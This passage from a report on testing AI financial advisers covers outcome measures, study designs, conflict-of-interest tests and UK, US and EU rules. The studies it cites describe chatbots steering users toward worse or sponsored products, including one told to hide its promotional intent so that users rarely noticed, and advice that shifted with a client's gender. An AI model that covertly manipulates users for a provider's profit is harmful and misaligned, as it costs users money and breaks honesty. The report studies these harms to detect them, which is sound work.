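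A high score also does not show that a chatbot can apply the rules of finance to a particular person, as the large swings in Gemini 3.8 Flash's advice illustrate.

### Who the clients are, and what else they own

Most of these measures can also mislead because of who chooses the service and what its records leave out. Suppose careful investors earn 6% a year on their own, careless ones earn 2%, and a robo-adviser adds 0.5 percentage points for both. If 80% of its clients are careful, its clients earn an average of 5.7%, including the 0.5 points it adds. If only 30% of other investors are careful, those investors earn an average of 3.2%. The service could truthfully advertise that its clients earn 2.5 points more than other people, although 2 of those points come from selection bias and only 0.5 from the service.

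Suppose one of those clients has $50,000 with the service and $150,000 in her employer's shares. The service's records show a well-diversified portfolio, but three quarters of her money is in one company. The robo-adviser earns her an extra $250 a year, while a 20% fall in her employer's shares would cost her $30,000.

| Measure | What it captures | How it misleads | Finding that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
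| Raw returns | What the portfolio earned | They mostly reflect markets, luck and the period chosen | Schwab's account beat its benchmark over one year and trailed it over three, five and eight |
| Sharpe ratio | Return for each unit of risk | It varies with the period and does not show whether the risk suits the client | Adding 2018 to 2019 cut the ratio of Schwab's retirement account from 1.71 to 0.27 |
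| Advertised fee | The charge for advice | It leaves out fund expenses and cash drag | Schwab charged no advisory fee but earned money from clients' cash |
| Number of holdings | How many separate investments a client owns | One holding can be a single company or a fund of thousands | Vanguard's clients diversified while holding fewer investments |
| Assets managed | The size of the business | They grow with markets and transfers | Schwab's $1.72 trillion covers far more than its robo-adviser |
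| Logins | Attention | More can mean better habits or needless trading | Logins rose in both France and India, with different results |
| Satisfaction and trust | How clients feel about the advice | People often cannot see errors or conflicts | Investors rated a chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund |
| Uptake | Whether people act on the advice | Persuasive bad advice also scores well | Korean savers followed AI advice without clearly better Sharpe ratios |
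| Correct answers | Financial knowledge | All errors count equally, and the client's situation may not count at all | ChatGPT predicted the most Spanish stocks correctly, but its portfolio did worst |

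## How can one test whether an AI adviser serves its users?

An AI adviser serves its users if it leaves them better off, after all costs, than they would have been without it. Testing this requires a measure of how well off people are and a believable estimate of what they would otherwise have done. The alternative might be a savings account, a target-date fund or a human adviser who charges 1% a year. Comparing the advice with the best possible advice is hard because, as An pointed out, researchers have not agreed on what that is after several decades of work.

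### Putting return, risk and cost into one number

The certainty equivalent makes portfolios with different risks comparable. For a simple investor who cares only about the average return and how much it varies, it is:

certainty equivalent = expected return − ½ × risk aversion × variance − added cost

In this formula, risk aversion is a number that is higher for people who dislike risk more, and returns are measured as the amount above the safe rate. Robo-advisers commonly use a version of it to choose portfolios, according to Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues in *Robo-advising: Learning Investors' Risk Preferences via Portfolio Choices*.

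Suppose a client with a risk aversion of 4 has a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 15%. The variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, so the deduction for risk is ½ × 4 × 0.0225 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The certainty equivalent is 5% − 4.5% = 0.5%.

An adviser then changes the portfolio. The expected return falls to 4.8%, volatility falls to 12.6%, and costs rise by 0.17 points, about the same increase as at Vanguard. The deduction for risk is now 3.18 points, so the certainty equivalent is 4.8 − 3.18 − 0.17 = 1.45%. A client with $100,000 has gained the equivalent of about $950 a year.

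The client could have had more than half of that gain without an adviser. Moving 16% of the old portfolio into a safe account would also have cut volatility to 12.6%, with an expected return of 4.2% and a certainty equivalent of 1.02%. The remaining 0.43 points come from the adviser's better portfolio. A client who moved 44% into the safe account would have reached 1.39%, almost as much as with the adviser. Whether the service deserves credit for the whole gain therefore depends on whether the client would have made that move without it.

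The answer also depends on the client's risk aversion. For someone with a risk aversion of 1, the same change lowers the certainty equivalent from 3.88% to 3.84%. Risk aversion is hard to measure. Alsabah and colleagues cite a study that gave the same investors six standard risk questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation for a range of plausible values and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

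### What each kind of test can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random offers | How offering advice affects real people | Whether the advice would help those who ignore the offer | About 5% of customers at a German brokerage accepted free advice |
| Changes in eligibility | How access affects people near the cut-off | The effect on everyone else | Wealthfront's less wealthy clients more than doubled after it cut its minimum |
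| Matched counterfactual accounts | How the proposed portfolio differs from what the same or a similar person holds | Whether people would keep to the proposal | Wealthfront's proposed portfolios had a 40% higher Sharpe ratio |
| Paired prompts that differ in one detail | Whether that detail changes the advice | Which version is better, and whether anyone follows it | A gender label explained a third of the gap in GPT-5.2's recommended stock funds |
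| Choices with a dominated product | Whether advice leads people to a choice that is worse whatever markets do | The quality of advice about risk, saving or debt | A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut correct choices from 64% to 34% |
| Simulated lifetimes | What decades of following the advice would lead to | Whether people would follow it, and anything the model omits | GPT-5.2's advice gave almost everyone $10,000 in savings by age 30 |

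Offering advice to people at random gives the best evidence about real users, but the trial must be large if few accept. Suppose advice raises the certainty equivalent by 1 percentage point for people who accept it, and 5% accept. The average across everyone offered advice then rises by only 0.05 points. Detecting an effect one-twentieth as large takes about 400 times as many people as a trial in which everyone accepts. Researchers can recover the effect on those who accepted by dividing 0.05 points by 5%, provided that the offer did not change the behavior of those who declined.

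Most people can already use a chatbot, so researchers have to vary access in an experiment. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment in which 374 participants made investment decisions with a search engine, a chatbot or no extra source of information. The chatbot made people more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it, but also strengthened their tendency to look for confirmation of what they already thought. Higher stock ownership alone therefore doesn't show that the chatbot left them better off.

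Without an experiment, a tester can match each user with a similar non-user and compare how the two change over time. An suggested this comparison for the Indian portfolio tool. The comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to all investors, such as a rising market. But matching doesn't rule out the possibility that keen investors might have reacted differently to the same market even without the tool.

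Paired prompts take little effort and can reveal faults that a knowledge test misses. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed AI models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Images with positive content raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of the chance that the risky investment was good, so a tester who asked only for those estimates would probably have missed the problem.

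A simulation is easy to repeat when developers release a new model. Choukhmane and colleagues propose using their simulation as a standard set of checks on whether advice keeps spending steady and investments diversified and rebalanced. But each simulated year was a new conversation, and the model had no memory of earlier ones, so the results could miss the benefits or harms of years of contact with the same adviser.

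### A practical protocol

A sensible test starts with the software alone and moves on to real customers. A bank that wants to offer an AI adviser to 100,000 customers could first test it with paired prompts and simulated lifetimes, then invite a random half of the customers in the first year and the rest a year later. Comparing the two halves during the first year would show the effect of the offer. The bank should publish its measures beforehand so that it can't pick the most flattering ones.

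The measures should cover the whole household's finances, including debts, workplace pensions and a partner's savings. Suppose a customer has $5,000 in savings and owes $5,000 on a credit card that charges 22%. If the adviser tells her to buy stocks with an expected return of 7%, her account should earn about $350 in a year, but paying off the card would have saved her $1,100 in interest. A bank that checked only its investment records would see the gain and wrongly count the advice as a success.

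Results by group matter because an average can hide serious harm. If advice gains 90 users $100 each and costs 10 users $600 each, the average user gains $30. The bank should compare people by wealth, age, sex, financial knowledge and debts. It should choose these groups in advance, because someone who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold will find, on average, one difference due to chance.

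The test also needs to cover market falls, when an adviser may have to disagree with its client. In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) modelled clients who want fewer stocks in a recession, when the expected reward for holding them is unusually high. In their model, cutting stocks then lowers the Sharpe ratio by more than buying the same amount would raise it. They conclude that keeping the original mix is a good compromise. They also find that an adviser can consult its clients too often, because people's answers reflect recent market performance. Wealthfront let clients change their risk score only once a month.

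But a client who wants to sell may have a good reason. A tester could simulate a 25% fall and send the adviser two messages, one from a client frightened by the news and one from a client who has also lost her job and will need the money within months. The two clients should get different advice. Once the service is running, the bank should record which customers sold, withdrew money or closed an account during a real fall, and compare them with customers it had not yet invited to use it.

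Agreement across users is a concern if it makes them trade together. For each investment and each day, the bank can subtract users' sales from their purchases and divide by the sum of the two. If users buy $900,000 of a stock and sell $100,000, the result is 0.8. A figure well above that of customers without the adviser suggests herding, though herding matters less if the users are buying what has just fallen. The bank cannot see whether other firms' customers made the same trades. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, argues that risks of this kind can't be seen by looking at one firm at a time and that regulators will need to monitor correlations between firms.

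### Changing only the provider's profit

A tester can find out whether a conflict of interest affects the advice by changing what the provider earns and keeping everything else the same. Suppose two funds follow the same index, and fund A charges 0.40% a year while fund B charges 0.10%. In one version of the service, the provider earns an extra $50 when a client buys A, and in the other, when a client buys B. Both versions receive the same messages from the same clients.

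If the service recommends fund A in 25% of conversations when A pays the provider more and in 10% when B does, the provider's profit has shifted the advice by 15 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations in each version, the margin of error is about 3 points. On an average investment of $20,000, the more expensive fund costs an extra $60 a year. If clients follow the advice, the shift costs them an average of $9 each a year (15% of $60), or $9 million a year for a million clients.

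Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a similar test with 2,012 people choosing a book. They made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so people would have chosen sponsored books about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect. People chose them 22.4% of the time with a search engine and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, people detected the promotion less than 10% of the time. Asking users whether an adviser seems biased therefore can't replace a test of what they choose.

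A test's result can depend on how the clients' messages are worded. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats earlier research in which most of 23 leading models, when gently steered, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations to zero in two OpenAI models and by a factor of 47, on average, in ten open-source ones. A tester who always asked for tables might pass a service that steers people who ask ordinary questions, so the messages should come from real users. The study fixes the models' random settings where possible and stores every reply so that others can check the result.

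Outsiders can watch for some conflicts of interest without a firm's help. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 7% of its answers and BlackRock's iShares funds in 3.4%, although fewer than 3% of users had mentioned any specific fund or stock symbol. Those figures are not evidence that anyone paid for the mentions. But if a company's share of mentions jumped soon after it signed an advertising deal with the chatbot's developer, that would be a reason to investigate.

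A service can pass the conflict test and still have a conflict. The firm may have left the cheapest funds out of both versions, or trained the model on data that rewarded profitable sales. People may also have made the conflicted decision before the software ran. Testing Schwab's service would have required recalculating the cash allocations without the minimum revenue for its bank. The tester therefore has to examine the funds on offer, the training and the design decisions as well as the conversations.

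### Who could run the tests, and with what data

Academics, journalists and consumer groups can already run paired prompts on any public chatbot, but they cannot see its hidden instructions, what its provider earns or what users did next. The provider can see all of this, but it has an incentive to choose easy tests. A reasonable arrangement is for the provider to supply the data, an independent auditor to choose the prompts and analyse the results, and the regulator to have access to the underlying records.

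For each recommendation, the firm would have to share the model version, its instructions, the client's details, the alternatives considered and what the firm would earn from each. For each customer, it would have to share whether they followed the advice, what they paid in fees and tax, and when they added or withdrew money. It would also need to share similar records for people who declined or left the service, because leaving them out would bring back selection bias.

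Greubel and colleagues also want firms to keep records of the recommendations and the alternatives. They suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit, though it can't prove that the advice was bad. Herweg, one of the researchers, told the University of Bayreuth (2026) that providers should have to monitor and audit the advice their AI gives.

Regulators could run some tests themselves. Mills recommends that the FCA consider building its own unit to assess AI models, because it may not be able to rely only on what firms and developers report. The unit would publish what it learned but would not certify models.

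### What regulators required in 2026

Britain has the most explicit rules of the three jurisdictions. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, part of the Consumer Duty rules, requires financial firms to regularly monitor their retail customers' outcomes. Firms must be able to tell whether their products offer fair value, whether one group of customers does worse than another with the same product, and whether the firm has caused harm. If they find a problem, they must identify its causes and act. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026) explains that firms must also report each year what they found and what they will do about it.

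Compliance is uneven. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) found that some firms used sales conversion rates or the number of completed reviews to measure how customers fared. Others agreed on remedies without checking whether they worked. One firm that sold high-risk products did better. It looked for customers whose deposits were large compared with their declared income, reviewed them individually, and closed the accounts of those who were borrowing to trade.

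These rules may not cover general-purpose chatbots. Mills reports that about 26% of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review, within three to six months of the July report, which activities it regulates.

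American rules focus more on how firms behave than on how well their customers do. For the fiscal year ending in September 2026, SEC examiners planned to check whether firms describe their automated tools accurately, whether controls match those descriptions and whether the advice meets legal obligations, according to Dorsey's *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025). A firm could pass the first two checks even if its service did not help its customers.

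American law gives the dominated-product test some support. Greubel and colleagues note that Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. The SEC has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a retail customer's best interest. The SEC's withdrawn 2023 proposal came closer to requiring a conflict test.

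In the European Union, the main investment law, MiFID II, makes a firm as responsible for automated advice as for human advice. According to Greubel and colleagues, the firm must act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest, check that the advice is suitable and consider whether an equivalent product would serve the client as well. A chatbot that uses someone's circumstances to recommend a particular fund generally counts as giving investment advice, but one that recommends only a provider may not. The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties, because it does not expressly list personalised investment advice among its high-risk uses. The MiFID II duties concern the quality of the advice and the firm's conduct, so a firm could meet them without running the household-level comparison described above.

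### Objections from firms

Firms object to the cost. The Insured Retirement Institute, an American trade group, said the 2023 proposal would have imposed "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and could have discouraged innovation, as 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports. The objection has some merit for tracking whole households for years, which a small firm could hardly afford, but much less for sending a chatbot 2,000 messages. The FCA accepts that small firms can monitor outcomes with a few well-chosen indicators, and a firm that already plans to launch a service in stages can choose at random which customers get it first for little extra money.

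Privacy is a harder problem, because a full test requires information about clients' debts, pensions and accounts at other firms. Paired prompts avoid this problem by using invented clients. To measure real outcomes, a firm could ask volunteers for access to their financial records, remove their names and publish only group totals. Volunteers may differ from other customers, so the results would be less representative, but they would still be more informative than complete records of only the accounts the firm manages.

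Firms can also object that nobody agrees on what makes a customer better off, and that they should not have to answer for falling markets. The British rules already address the second objection, since a firm need not remove a product's inherent risks if it reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted them. People do disagree about welfare, as the example with two levels of risk aversion showed, but a dominated product is worse for everyone. The conflict test doesn't need a theory of welfare either, because if the advice changes when only the provider's profit has changed, the client's interests cannot be the reason.
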